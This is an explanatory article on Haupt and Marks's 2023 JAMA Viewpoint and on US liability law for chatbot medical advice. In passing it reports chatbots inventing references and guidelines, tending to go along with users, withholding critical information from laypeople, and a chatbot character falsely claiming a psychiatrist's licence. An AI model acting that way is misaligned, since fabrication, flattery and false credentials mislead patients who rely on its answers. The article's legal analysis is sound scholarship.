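# Haupt and Marks's "AI-Generated Medical Advice—GPT and Beyond" (JAMA, 2023) and who answers for a chatbot's medical advice

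## The 2023 article and the distinction it draws

"AI-Generated Medical Advice—GPT and Beyond" is a short opinion article about the medical advice people get from large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Claudia Haupt, a professor of law and political science at Northeastern University, wrote it with Mason Marks, a law professor who also holds a medical degree. *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, published it as a Viewpoint in 2023 (volume 329, issue 16, pages 1349–1350). This account relies on published descriptions of the article and on works that cite it.

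OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on an LLM, in November 2022. Haupt and Marks's Viewpoint appeared early, and was online within about four months of the release. A notice about it on a medical news site, Links Medicus' *AI-generated medical advice* (2023), is dated 4 April. By May 2024, a PubMed search for "ChatGPT" returned more than 3,000 results, according to *Physician awareness of, interest in, and current use of artificial intelligence*.

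Northeastern University School of Law, Haupt's employer, summarised the article in a short announcement, *Haupts’ “AI-generated Medical Advice—GPT and Beyond” Published in JAMA*. According to the announcement, Haupt and Marks survey the medical uses of a generative pretrained transformer (GPT, the kind of model behind ChatGPT) and ask whether patients and clinicians need new forms of regulation to limit the safety and legal risks. They distinguish between a clinician using a chatbot as a tool while treating a patient and a patient consulting the chatbot without a clinician.

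Later citations give some idea of the article's detail. Erren, Lewis and Shaw (2023), in *Brave (in a) new world*, an essay on the ethics of chatbot advice, draw from it the rule of thumb that patients may come to harm and the clinician may be liable where AI replaces the clinician's judgment. They also cite it on whether doctors who don't use AI could one day be accused of substandard care. Haupt (2024), in *Asking the Right Questions*, cites it for the physical harm that can follow when people act on "hallucinations", the false statements that LLMs produce in the same fluent tone as true ones.

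### The law around a doctor's advice

Patients value a doctor's advice because the doctor knows things they do not, which also makes the advice hard for them to check. US law therefore attaches duties of competence, loyalty and disclosure to the professional relationship, the legally recognised tie between a licensed professional and a patient or client. A court may infer this relationship when a person asks a physician for advice and the physician agrees to give it, even online.

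Some of the protection applies before a doctor gives any advice. States license doctors only after they complete their training and pass examinations, and state medical boards can discipline them afterwards. Once the doctor-patient relationship exists, the doctor is a fiduciary, someone who must act carefully and in the patient's interest. Informed consent also requires the doctor to explain a treatment's important risks before the patient agrees to it.

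In a malpractice case, the patient has to show that the clinician breached the standard of care and so caused an injury. The standard is what a reasonable clinician in the same specialty and circumstances would do, and courts usually determine it from clinical practice guidelines and expert testimony (Chun, 2023, *Who's Liable for Bad Medical Advice in the Age of ChatGPT?*). Haupt's earlier work describes the standard as customary care, meaning what the profession in fact does. The two definitions often give the same result, but a standard based on custom protects a doctor who uses a poorly understood treatment that colleagues also use, and exposes one who adopts a new tool before they do to liability.

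Product liability, a separate body of law, makes the maker or seller of a product responsible for injuries caused by a defect or a missing warning, whether or not the injured person trusted or met them. In medicine, the learned intermediary doctrine connects the two bodies of law. Etkin and Joralemon (2026) explain in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* that a drug maker meets its duty to warn by warning the prescribing clinician, who knows the patient and becomes responsible for passing the warning on. If the clinician fails to do so, the patient's claim is for malpractice or lack of informed consent.

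### Where the distinction comes from

Haupt had drawn this distinction years before ChatGPT. *Artificial Professional Advice* (2019) discussed patient-facing applications and AI used by professionals in separate parts. Other scholars at the time wanted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to regulate medical AI as a device, or proposed a new agency for algorithms in general. Haupt wanted to start with the relationship between doctor and patient and how a given tool affects it. Under this approach, the same software can raise a minor or a serious legal problem, depending on who reads its output.

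Haupt began her discussion of professional-use AI with clinical decision support. A clinician enters a patient's data, and the program makes a recommendation if the patient crosses a threshold drawn from published guidelines. The physician can look up the guideline and is free to ignore the recommendation. With machine learning, the physician often can't check the basis for a recommendation because nobody can reconstruct how the system arrived at it. But a licensed person still decides whether the output becomes advice, so Haupt stipulated that the "professional" remains the human, at least for the time being. She thought existing law could cope with most AI of this kind.

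Haupt discussed the services patients use in order of difficulty. WebMD makes medical information easier to find, but readers still need someone to interpret it and apply it to their own case, so the doctor's role changes little. Talkspace connects users with human therapists by text or video and resembles telemedicine. The hardest case was Dr. A.I., a HealthTap program that people could consult through Amazon's Alexa. Its disclaimer stated that it was not a doctor, but Haupt expected people to consult it about medical problems anyway. She also noted that a website lists several possibilities, while a person who hears one spoken answer may take it for the correct one. She considered machine-learning AI that advises patients with no provider in between the greatest challenge to the existing framework.

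The argument relies heavily on the stipulation that the professional is human. When a clinician uses the chatbot, the clinician answers for the advice, but when a patient uses it directly, no professional does. Haupt's response was that the duties should follow the service, so a platform that provides therapy should owe its users everything a therapist owes. This is a proposal about what the law should require, and courts are free to reject it. The article has nonetheless reached people who shape malpractice law. According to Haupt's list of publications, it is cited in a March 2024 draft of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* on medical malpractice (section 5, comment f). The American Law Institute writes the Restatements to set out the common law for judges, who often follow them.

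A companion article by Haupt, *Governing A.I.’s Professional Advice* (2019), extends the argument to lawyers, accountants and other advisers, and examines the existing rules one at a time. An AI does not yet need its own licence while a licensed human supervises it, although Haupt points out that a licensed professional who does not understand the technology cannot supervise it properly. She argues that a system should need a licence before it gives advice unsupervised. Professional discipline is poorly suited to AI because the threat of losing a licence changes how a doctor behaves, but not how a machine-learning model does. Disciplining the programmers instead makes less sense the more the model's errors come from what it learned by itself. Haupt would place any new duties on the human who uses the AI.

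For systems that act with real autonomy, Haupt turned to product liability, which has two tests for a defective design. Under the older test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the newer one, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks. Haupt thought both tests could still apply as the technology moves from tool to autonomous system.

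She also argues that the states should regulate professional AI, because they already license the professions and their courts decide malpractice cases. She responds to the worry about a patchwork of rules by noting that medical malpractice has largely moved from local standards to a national one while remaining state law. To the worry that states lack technical expertise, she replies that knowledge of the profession matters too. These answers are convincing for a tool that doctors supervise, but less so for a chatbot that one company offers in the same form nationwide, because that single product would be subject to fifty licensing systems.

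### One wrong answer, two situations

Paxlovid, an antiviral treatment for COVID-19, contains ritonavir, which slows the body's breakdown of verapamil, a common drug for high blood pressure. When a patient takes both, verapamil builds up and blood pressure can fall dangerously low. When researchers asked ChatGPT whether a patient could safely take the two together, it reported no interaction. Etkin and Joralemon take this case from a 2024 study by Grossman, Zerilli and Nathan, who found that nearly three-quarters of ChatGPT's answers to drug questions were incomplete or wrong. The chatbot also made up some references when asked for them.

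Suppose first that a doctor asks ChatGPT the question, believes the answer and prescribes Paxlovid to a patient on verapamil, who collapses and is hurt in the fall. Every duty described above applies. The doctor holds a licence that a state board can restrict, owed the patient care and loyalty, and had to mention a serious interaction before the patient agreed to the treatment. There is little dispute about the standard of care, since Etkin and Joralemon note that any prescriber would recognise the danger. The patient has an ordinary malpractice claim, and relying on a chatbot does not excuse the doctor, because a clinician has to check what the tool produces.

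It is less clear whether the doctor also had to tell the patient about using ChatGPT. In 2019, Haupt raised the possibility of a special consent rule for AI, but she quoted the health-law scholar Nicholson Price, who doubted that a reasonable patient would find such details important.

OpenAI's liability in this first case is also uncertain. Etkin and Joralemon think the learned intermediary doctrine may shield an AI developer from failure-to-warn claims when a physician stands between the software and the patient. But they are discussing software built into electronic health records that flags interactions as part of a supervised workflow, which only loosely resembles a doctor typing a question into a general chatbot.

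The patient might instead ask the chatbot herself. She takes verapamil, has COVID-19, and wants to know whether she can safely take a relative's leftover Paxlovid. She gets the same answer and suffers the same fall. This time nobody who gave advice holds a licence, so no board can act. There is no professional relationship, so there are no fiduciary duties and no duty to explain risks. Malpractice law has no standard to apply because it covers the conduct of professionals, and no professional was involved. The patient is also the person least able to spot the mistake.

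She may have a claim against the company. Etkin and Joralemon reason that when no clinician stands between the developer and the patient, the basis for shielding the developer no longer applies, and the developer owes a manufacturer's duty directly to the patient. They could not say whether the claim would rest on strict product liability, negligence or another theory. According to *Generative AI in Health Care and Liability Risks for Physicians* (2023), no US court had considered liability for injuries from AI-generated medical information as of July 2023. Three years later, Etkin and Joralemon still described the question as unsettled.

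Etkin and Joralemon argue that a chatbot's bad advice differs from the kind patients have always picked up from websites and neighbours. They say a chatbot tailors its reply to the person asking, tends to go along with what the user wants, and invites a back-and-forth that leaves people attached to the result. They also cite an experiment in which lay participants could not reliably tell inaccurate AI answers from a physician's, which is some evidence for a point close to Haupt's observation about the spoken answer. They accept that there is force in the objection that the law has never given patients someone to sue for every piece of bad advice.

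None of this shows that the woman with the leftover pills would have done better without the chatbot. Etkin and Joralemon stress that a chatbot may give people who cannot see or afford a doctor information they would otherwise lack. Marks answered the argument that chatbots at least improve on a web search, or "Dr. Google", by calling that "a little bit of a disappointing bar to set", as quoted in Pain News Network's *ChatGPT Is Replacing Dr. Google*.

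### The later articles in JAMA

Haupt and Marks returned to the subject twice in the same journal. Their second piece, "AI Chatbots, Health Privacy, and Challenges to HIPAA Compliance", appeared later in 2023. HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, is the main US health privacy law, and its Privacy Rule binds "covered entities", chiefly health-care providers and insurers. The distinction between the two situations reappears here, because a patient who types her symptoms into a consumer chatbot cannot count on the legal duty of confidentiality that a therapist would owe her.

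To ask whether chatbots could comply with HIPAA, Haupt and Marks wrote, "is to pose the wrong question", since compliance would not guarantee privacy or address the larger imbalance of power between companies and patients. Part of the reason is that HIPAA treats data as safe once someone has removed the identifying details, but others can often still work out whose data they are. Haupt's 2024 essay gives an older example of how little formal disclosure achieves. Of 36 leading apps for depression and quitting smoking, 29 sent data to Facebook or Google services, but only 12 disclosed this in their privacy policies. In *A Roadmap Out of Health Law’s Privacy Fallacy for the AI Age* (2026), Haupt extends the argument and calls for rules that hold companies accountable for the harm their data practices cause. According to Haupt's list, the World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large multi-modal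 models cites the 2023 privacy piece. The list records no such citation for the article on medical advice.

The third piece, "FTC Regulation of AI-Generated Medical Disinformation", followed in 2024. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair and deceptive business practices. In June 2023, Chun credited Haupt alone with suggesting that the FTC could treat bad AI-generated medical advice as such a practice. The commission's authority does not depend on a professional relationship, so it can act against a company even if the user never saw a doctor.

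## When a clinician uses the chatbot

In 2019, Haupt was confident that existing law could handle most AI used by professionals, partly because custom already protects doctors who use accepted treatments that nobody fully understands. On this view, a machine-learning system with hidden workings poses a familiar problem. The doctor should treat its output like a laboratory result that may be wrong, ask whether it fits the patient, and get more information if it doesn't.

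The 2023 article may not call for new regulation, since the announcement by Northeastern University School of Law leaves open whether Haupt and Marks thought it necessary. Erren, Lewis and Shaw draw from the article a warning about AI that replaces a clinician's judgment. Lawyers commonly give doctors the same warning, and also advise them to use AI to augment their judgment.

Iong (2026) writes in *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* that most legal experts hold the human professional responsible when AI only assists, just as if the doctor had misread a test. Chun doubted that a court would find that reasonable clinicians rely on ChatGPT in place of their own judgment. Chun added that some experts would limit doctors' use of it to tasks such as brainstorming, filling in forms and putting jargon into plain language.

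But the advice may not tell a doctor very much. In *ChatGPT and Physicians’ Malpractice Risk* (2023), Mello and Guha, responding to lawyers in general, objected that no competent physician would follow a model blindly anyway. They argued that doctors need to know how to use a model to augment their judgment in a way they can defend in court. Mello is a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, where Guha was a law student.

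Since no court had ruled on chatbots, Mello and Guha looked at how courts had treated clinical practice guidelines. Some courts let doctors defend themselves by showing they had followed a reputable guideline, and some let patients cite a departure from one as evidence of negligence. Experts then testified about the guideline's reliability and whether it suited the patient. Courts have treated other reference works similarly. In *Spensieri v. Lasky* (1999), New York's highest court held that an expert could draw on the Physicians' Desk Reference, a compendium of drug information, but that the book alone could not establish the standard of care.

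The comparison is useful to doctors because they can ask the same two questions about a chatbot's answer. Reliability is the harder one to judge. A guideline has a named author and a fixed text that an expert can examine, while a chatbot writes a new answer each time, and its answers may differ. Mello and Guha advised physicians to use chatbots only to supplement more traditional sources, because chatbots were not yet highly accurate. But in a Stanford interview, *Exploring Liability Risks of Using AI Tools in Patient Care*, Mello said that lawyers' very conservative advice could keep doctors from doing things that would help patients.

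### Reasoning that a doctor cannot check

A doctor who uses a chatbot to support her judgment has to be able to evaluate its answers. Mindy Duffourc and Sara Gerke, then both at Penn State Dickinson Law, doubted that she always can. Their *Generative AI in Health Care and Liability Risks for Physicians* (*JAMA*, July 2023) cites Haupt and Marks. Because an LLM is a "black box" whose reasoning even its developers often cannot reconstruct, a physician may have no independent way to check what it tells her. Asking ChatGPT for sources did not solve the problem, since its sources could be fabricated.

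Duffourc and Gerke concluded that the standard of care in 2023 did not include using generative AI to treat patients. But they thought that if it became commonplace, and especially if the FDA authorised it, a doctor who relied on it might breach the standard only if she should have known that the output was wrong. Under that standard, a patient could no longer win merely by showing that the doctor had trusted a chatbot.

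Physicians' use of LLMs has spread. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of harmful errors in AI recommendations, reports that 66% of American physicians use LLMs and describes second opinions as a routine use. But asking for a second opinion falls short of treating a patient on the chatbot's word, and only the latter would make reliance customary.

Customary practice may also count for less than it once did. In May 2024 the American Law Institute approved a restatement of malpractice law, a draft of which had cited Haupt and Marks. According to Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025), the restatement shifts the standard from customary practice towards reasonable care, and encourages courts to consider evidence-based guidelines even where custom falls short of them. A doctor who trusted a chatbot because her colleagues did could still be negligent if good evidence showed that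 the tool was unreliable for that purpose.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology study, takes a more hopeful view of the black box. It counts LLMs' ability to explain a diagnosis in ordinary language as a strength, since this can help a physician verify the diagnosis. Xu (2026), in *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, replies that such an explanation is just more output and does not show how the model reached its answer. A genuine citation may also fail to support the claim, which the physician will discover only by reading the source.

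Xu is probably right about where the explanation comes from, but a doctor can still check a stated reason against the patient's chart or a drug label without knowing how the model produced it. She may not have time to do so. Two Johns Hopkins researchers and a physician, quoted in Healthcare Brew (2025), called it "an immense, almost superhuman, burden" to expect doctors to judge for themselves when to trust AI.

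### The learned intermediary doctrine

If the doctor could not have caught the error, the patient might sue the chatbot's maker instead. The learned intermediary doctrine could block her claim, because under it a maker that has adequately warned the doctor has met its duty to warn.

If the maker's warning to the doctor was inadequate, the patient can still sue the maker, but she has to show that a better warning would have made a difference. The California Supreme Court made this easier in *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), a medical device case that Xu discusses. Even if a stronger warning would not have changed the doctor's decision, the patient can meet this requirement by showing that the doctor would have passed the warning on and that a prudent patient would then have refused the treatment.

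The doctrine concerns warnings, so claims about defective design are still possible. Medical Economics gives the example of Philips, which recalled millions of breathing devices in 2021 because their foam was breaking down. Doctors had recommended the machines and managed the patients who used them, but liability ended up with the manufacturer.

Etkin and Joralemon think the doctrine may protect an AI developer when a physician reviews the output, but not when the chatbot advises a patient directly. They set aside a Utah pilot that fits neither description, in which the Doctronic platform itself renews some prescriptions.

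The doctrine fits badly even when a doctor stands between the developer and the patient. Etkin and Joralemon acknowledge that scholars question whether a physician can act as a meaningful intermediary for a system whose reasoning she cannot see. Xu calls the doctrine a categorical mismatch for generative AI. It presumes that the clinician is well placed to evaluate the product's risks, but when an LLM makes up evidence, the developer is better placed than a busy doctor to detect the failure. A drug label also warns of a particular interaction, while the OpenAI terms that Duffourc and Gerke quoted in 2023 warned only that output could be incorrect. So general a warning seems to give a doctor little of use to tell a patient, and a court might well find it inadequate.

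Xu illustrates the problem with an invented case. An 82-year-old patient who weighs 58 kg and has poor kidney function needs the blood thinner apixaban. Under the drug's label, patients who meet at least two of three criteria for age, weight and kidney function should get half the usual dose of 5 mg twice daily. This patient meets all three, but the hospital's LLM recommends the full dose and quotes a guideline that does not exist. The doctor, short of time, approves it, and the patient has a severe haemorrhage. Under current law the doctor is primarily liable. Xu would shift part of the liability to the developer if the false answer was dangerous, came with fabricated support and was not feasible to verify. The example fits the last condition poorly, since the correct dose is on the drug's label. The proposal would matter more for errors that doctors couldn't catch by checking a standard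 reference.

### Asking patients about AI, and consulting it

Etkin and Joralemon regard a possible duty to ask patients about chatbot use as a more urgent consequence for doctors. As such use becomes foreseeable, they argue, a doctor who fails to ask about it may fall below the standard of care. This duty would come from ordinary malpractice law, not the learned intermediary doctrine.

Accreditation standards for US hospitals already require clinicians to ask about every substance a patient takes, including supplements and herbal remedies, so if she has taken a relative's Paxlovid, it should come up, whatever led her to take it. The standards don't cover drugs a patient is thinking of taking, prescriptions she has stopped on a chatbot's advice, or diagnoses she has formed with its help, and Etkin and Joralemon want doctors to ask about these too. They propose one extra question at intake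 and a note of how the doctor dealt with the answer.

Some evidence suggests that the risk is foreseeable. In a 2024 survey of 2,406 US adults, 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those users, or about 7% of everyone surveyed, had changed their medications because of it. Yet in an AMA survey of nearly 1,700 physicians, 29% had never had a patient disclose AI use. Patients may not mention it because nobody asks. Research on herbal and similar remedies found that patients disclose them only about a third of the time, often for that reason.

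This is a good argument for asking the question, but a weaker one for holding a doctor liable for not asking. Etkin and Joralemon do not show that reasonable doctors already ask it, and they cite no professional standard that requires it. A doctor could discover a stopped prescription without mentioning AI, by asking whether the patient still takes it. An injured patient would have to prove that the missing question caused her harm, which means showing that, if asked, she would have disclosed the advice and let the doctor talk her out of it. Etkin and Joralemon observe that patients tend to resist correction of advice they have drawn out of a chatbot.

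The converse claim, that a doctor could commit malpractice by not consulting AI, is older. Price, Gerke and Cohen wrote about it in *JAMA* in 2019, and Haupt asked that year what would happen to the standard of care once AI became better at diagnosis than doctors. Haupt cited *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios that could have warned of a storm, although most tugs did not carry them. Following common practice may therefore not protect a profession that is slow to adopt a useful tool.

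David Simon, a law professor, told Medical Economics that he expects AI to change the standard of care gradually, in certain subspecialties, and that much will depend on how many peers use a given tool and whether the FDA regulates it as a device. In focus groups run by Gerke's team, 18 US and European surgeons did not consider AI part of the current standard, though many expected it to become so. This suggests that specialised, validated tools will become part of the standard well before a general chatbot does. Insurance may have a similar effect, since some insurers now add terms for practices that rely heavily on AI, often limiting cover to FDA-approved uses.

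Deepika Srivastava of The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, said doctors could be at fault either for ignoring AI or for relying on it too heavily. As of October 2025, she knew of no US malpractice case in which AI was central. Iong worries that doctors will defer to AI against their own judgment because they expect a court to fault them if they overrule the AI and it turns out to be right.

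### How often doctors catch the errors

Studies can partly answer whether a doctor's review protects patients, but the early ones used systems that are now well out of date. In a 2024 trial, which *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises, 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with conventional resources only, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so it could have helped the doctors who had it more than it did.

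*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment on mammograms that showed the opposite failure. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, which suggests that expertise protects a doctor only partly. The AI was simulated and the researchers chose its error rate, so the figures measure how people respond to advice they believe comes from a machine and are little evidence of how often mistakes happen in practice.

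More recent work finds a clearer benefit but the same weakness. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions first unaided and then with an LLM. Across 736 responses, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians also rated whether the sources that came with the LLM's answer supported it. They resisted 92% of the incorrect advice when they judged that no source supported it, but only 35% when they judged that at least one did. Supporting citations also raised their acceptance of correct advice from 34% to 77%.

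The researchers did not assign the ratings at random, so a doctor who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources generously. Still, the result casts some doubt on the common advice to check a chatbot's references, because doctors who judged that a source supported a wrong answer usually accepted the answer. If a court asks whether a doctor should have known that the output was wrong, the doctor may honestly reply that they checked the citation, and this defence may be fairly common.

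It is also unclear how much the doctor adds. In a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews, doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. But the doctor and the AI together did not reliably do better than the AI alone. Trials like these usually start from a case that someone has already written up, so the AI's score doesn't reflect the doctor's work in a clinic of examining the patient and deciding what to tell the chatbot.

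## When a patient asks the chatbot directly

Duffourc and Gerke warned in July 2023, in *Generative AI in Health Care and Liability Risks for Physicians*, that an injured patient may have nobody to sue when no doctor is involved. If a court treats the chatbot as a product, its maker can argue that the patient accepted the risk or contributed to her own injury by relying on the answer despite the warnings. Consumer law might cover deceptive answers, but nobody yet knew whether federal law made chatbot makers immune. They cite Haupt and Marks for this last point, which suggests that the 2023 Viewpoint raised it.

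ChatGPT told users to consult a doctor, but usually answered their medical questions confidently anyway. Because the answers seemed personal, Duffourc and Gerke expected some patients to rely on them to save the cost or time of a visit. They wanted physicians to explain the risks to patients, including that there may be no one to hold liable. Patients who use a chatbot because they can't see a doctor will not hear that explanation.

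### Bad advice as protected speech

Even apart from the problem of a missing defendant, the First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech, limits what the government can do about bad advice. Haupt sets out the rule in *Pseudoprofessional Advice*, a 2023 law review article. The First Amendment is no defence to a malpractice claim within a professional relationship, but outside one the government generally may not regulate speech because of its content, so good and bad advice get the same protection. As a result, the law punishes a doctor for giving bad advice to one patient but permits the same advice to millions of viewers, which Haupt calls the "Dr. Oz paradox", after the television doctor.

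Haupt wrote the article about human professionals, in response to doctors who spread false claims about COVID-19. She argued that licensing boards should in some cases be able to discipline professionals whose public advice contradicts their profession's knowledge. She rejected both malpractice-style suits over public statements and the traditional answer that more speech will correct bad speech. Her remedy would not work for a chatbot, because OpenAI has no medical licence for a board to take away.

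Chun applied Haupt's view to chatbots in June 2023. In Chun's summary, Haupt holds that the First Amendment broadly protects individuals who give wrong medical advice outside professional relationships. She still saw a role for the FTC and suggested that the FDA could hold developers responsible if ChatGPT makes false medical claims. Chun's summary does not settle whether a chatbot's output has the same protection as a person's speech.

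A chatbot's answer also resembles a consultation more than a television programme does. Haupt quotes Justice White's 1985 opinion in *Lowe v. SEC*, which said professional duties require a "personal nexus" between professional and client. A television doctor knows nothing about any particular viewer, while a patient may give a chatbot their symptoms and list of drugs. The closest human example in Haupt's article, in a footnote, is a physician who tells a friend to treat COVID-19 with zinc and a gallon of diet tonic water. The advice is personal but not professional, and Haupt thought the law would probably treat it like public speech. By that reasoning, the First Amendment would also protect a chatbot's tailored answer, unless a court gave more weight to the tailoring than to the absence of a professional.

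### The FDA and the FTC

The FDA regulates medical devices, and software is a device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing or treating disease. Chun saw no evidence that OpenAI had designed ChatGPT as one. Zegarelli and Herling's *The AI Search Engine Doctor Is Always In* (2023) explains that the FDA can determine intended use from a company's statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. But under a rule the agency revised in 2021, it generally cannot rely only on the company's knowledge that people use the product for an unapproved medical purpose. Zegarelli and Herling concluded that the FDA could not regulate a general chatbot unless the company promoted or encouraged medical use.

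That argument was strong in early 2023 but has since weakened. In *Defensive AI*, a draft article on liability for withheld medical information, Gringras cites OpenAI's figure that forty million people a day ask ChatGPT health questions. Under the FDA's rule, even that number would not show intent. Gringras adds that AI companies now build dedicated health features and advertise their systems as reliable and capable. The FDA could more plausibly infer a medical purpose from those choices.

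The FDA's latest guidance on decision-support software does little to resolve the matter. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some of this software from device regulation, but DLA Piper (2026) notes that the exemption is for software used by health-care providers. One condition is that the provider can independently review the basis for a recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists consumer-facing tools and AI among the subjects left out of the FDA's January 2026 revision of its guidance on the exemption. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms only that existing policies still apply to device software intended for patients or caregivers.

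The FDA commissioner nevertheless presented the change as a way to promote AI innovation. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the guidance never mentions AI and that the agency issued it without seeking public comment.

A company that builds a program to tell patients which drugs they can take together cannot use the exemption, because no clinician checks the output. Somewhat oddly, a company whose general chatbot gives the same advice may avoid device regulation altogether if it does not intend the chatbot for medical use. The FDA had not reviewed any generative AI system by July 2023, according to Duffourc and Gerke. It does not appear to have treated a general-purpose chatbot as an unapproved device since then.

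The FTC's power over deceptive practices depends on what a company leads its customers to expect, not on whether its product has a medical purpose. Hall Render's *FTC Proposes Section 5 Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026) describes a statement the commission proposed in July 2026. The FTC judges the "net impression" of advertising, design and disclosures together, so an accurate disclosure may not be enough if the rest of the product suggests something different. A company that advertises its chatbot's medical knowledge therefore could not rely on a disclaimer in its terms of service.

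The FTC has used this power against AI companies since 2023, though the best-documented cases are not about medical advice. Shadow AI Watch's *FTC AI Enforcement Playbook* describes two settlements from 2025. Workado advertised 98% accuracy for a tool that detects AI-written text, but independent testing found 74.5% on mixed content and 53.2% on non-academic text. DoNotPay's case is closer to medical advice because the company sold AI legal help in place of a licensed professional.

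Both settlements concerned companies' claims about their products. The FTC would have a harder time acting against a company that never promised reliable medical advice but whose chatbot got one drug interaction wrong. An FTC order would also do little for the injured patient, who cannot sue under the FTC Act. Chun thought such a patient might have a claim against OpenAI under consumer protection law, but noted in 2023 that nobody had tested this.

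According to The Jerusalem Post, Pennsylvania has acted over a chatbot character that was presented as a psychiatrist, claimed to hold a state medical licence and gave an investigator a fake licence number. A state can punish a false claim to be a doctor more easily than a wrong answer, because fraud has never had full First Amendment protection. But a patient who asks an ordinary chatbot about Paxlovid isn't deceived in this way, because she knows she isn't talking to a doctor.

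### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for content that someone else provides. If a search engine leads a patient to a dangerous health page, the search company is generally not liable. A chatbot company can claim the same protection only if someone else provided the chatbot's answer.

Many lawyers doubted this from the start. Chun reported the view that ChatGPT falls outside Section 230's shield because it writes an individual response to each prompt and does far more than pass on other people's information. Gringras bases the argument on the statute's wording, which is written for a platform that carries content created by someone else. When a chatbot writes a medical answer, there is no separate creator, since the patient supplied only a question. Senator Ron Wyden and former Representative Chris Cox, who wrote Section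 230, said in 2023 that it does not cover generative AI's output. A federal appeals court went further in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), holding that even a platform's algorithmic recommendations of other people's content can fall outside the shield.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, disagrees. It argues that an AI system probably qualifies as an "interactive computer service", the kind of business that Section 230 protects, and that it produces nothing until a user types something in. But the statute protects such a service only for content that someone else provided, and the patient who asked about Paxlovid and verapamil did not provide the false statement that the two drugs don't interact. R Street accepts that the statute as written may not cover every use of generative AI, but says its spirit should apply to personalised medicine. That is an argument for Congress to change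 the law. A Section 230 defence would be more plausible if a chatbot merely reproduced a passage from someone else's website.

Companies have rarely used Section 230 to defend chatbots so far. Character.AI did not raise it in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida lawsuit over its chatbot, and Gringras knew of no one who had seriously argued in court that it covers chatbots. How Section 230 applies to a chatbot's medical advice is still untested. If it does not apply, the patient must still show that the company owed her a duty or sold her a defective product.

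### Liability and access to information

R Street objects mainly to the goal of making companies liable. It notes that Americans spend more than two hours to get about 20 minutes with a doctor, and that many struggle with the cost. A chatbot gives them an immediate answer for little or nothing. R Street predicts that companies will stop offering personalised medical answers if they become liable for every harmful thing people do with them. Companies would also tend to design their products for the most restrictive state, so one legislature could limit what people everywhere can ask.

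This is a serious objection, because people with no doctor to turn to would lose the most. A wrong answer may harm an identifiable person, but it is hard to count the patients who never got a useful answer. R Street would still hold bad actors accountable for real harm through existing law and the courts, and would let people use AI without a doctor if they first consent to the risks.

But R Street also wants the spirit of Section 230 to apply, which would prevent some of the people it expects to rely on the courts from suing. Consent doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a patient who agrees in general terms that a chatbot can be wrong still doesn't know that Paxlovid is dangerous with her blood-pressure drug.

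Gringras argues that companies can also be liable for saying too little. The draft opens with a patient who has persistent headaches, trouble with her peripheral vision and unexplained weight loss. The chatbot mentions eye strain and suggests that she see a doctor if the symptoms continue. When a physician describes the same symptoms, the chatbot lists a pituitary tumour as a leading concern and recommends a brain scan. Gringras bases the example on his own study of six leading models, which found that they gave physicians critical information that they withheld from laypeople.

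US law does not usually require anyone to help a stranger. But under section 323 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a person who starts to help must do so with reasonable care, and is liable if carelessness increases the risk of harm or if the other person relies on the help and is harmed as a result. Gringras cites *Florence v. Goldberg* (1978), a New York case in which police had regularly posted a guard at a school crossing and parents came to depend on the guard. When a car hit a child on a day the guard was absent, the court held the city liable. Gringras argues that a company that answers health questions every day invites reliance in the same way, and that a falsely reassuring answer can remove the worry that would have sent the patient to a doctor.

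Gringras argues that this would not make every encyclopaedia liable for what it leaves out, because the duty extends only to the service actually undertaken, and a personal assessment of someone's symptoms is a different service from a list of links. Whether the answer made the patient worse off is a harder question. Gringras compares her with someone who got no answer and stayed worried, but some patients would otherwise have searched the web, found something equally reassuring and stayed at home.

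If courts accepted this theory, companies would owe patients a duty even without a professional relationship, which they otherwise would not. This would matter even more for plainly wrong answers than for omissions, because carelessness is easier to prove. It would also weaken R Street's prediction that liability leads companies to say less, since a vague answer could create as much liability as a wrong one. But companies could still avoid the duty by refusing all medical questions, the outcome R Street fears most.

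### *Chiles v. Salazar*

In March 2026, the US Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* changed the First Amendment side of the argument. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado, treats clients only by talking to them. A 2019 state law banned licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, known as conversion therapy, but allowed them to support a minor's identity exploration or gender transition. Chiles challenged the ban only as it applied to her talk therapy. The lower courts refused to block the law because they considered it a regulation of professional conduct that affected speech incidentally.

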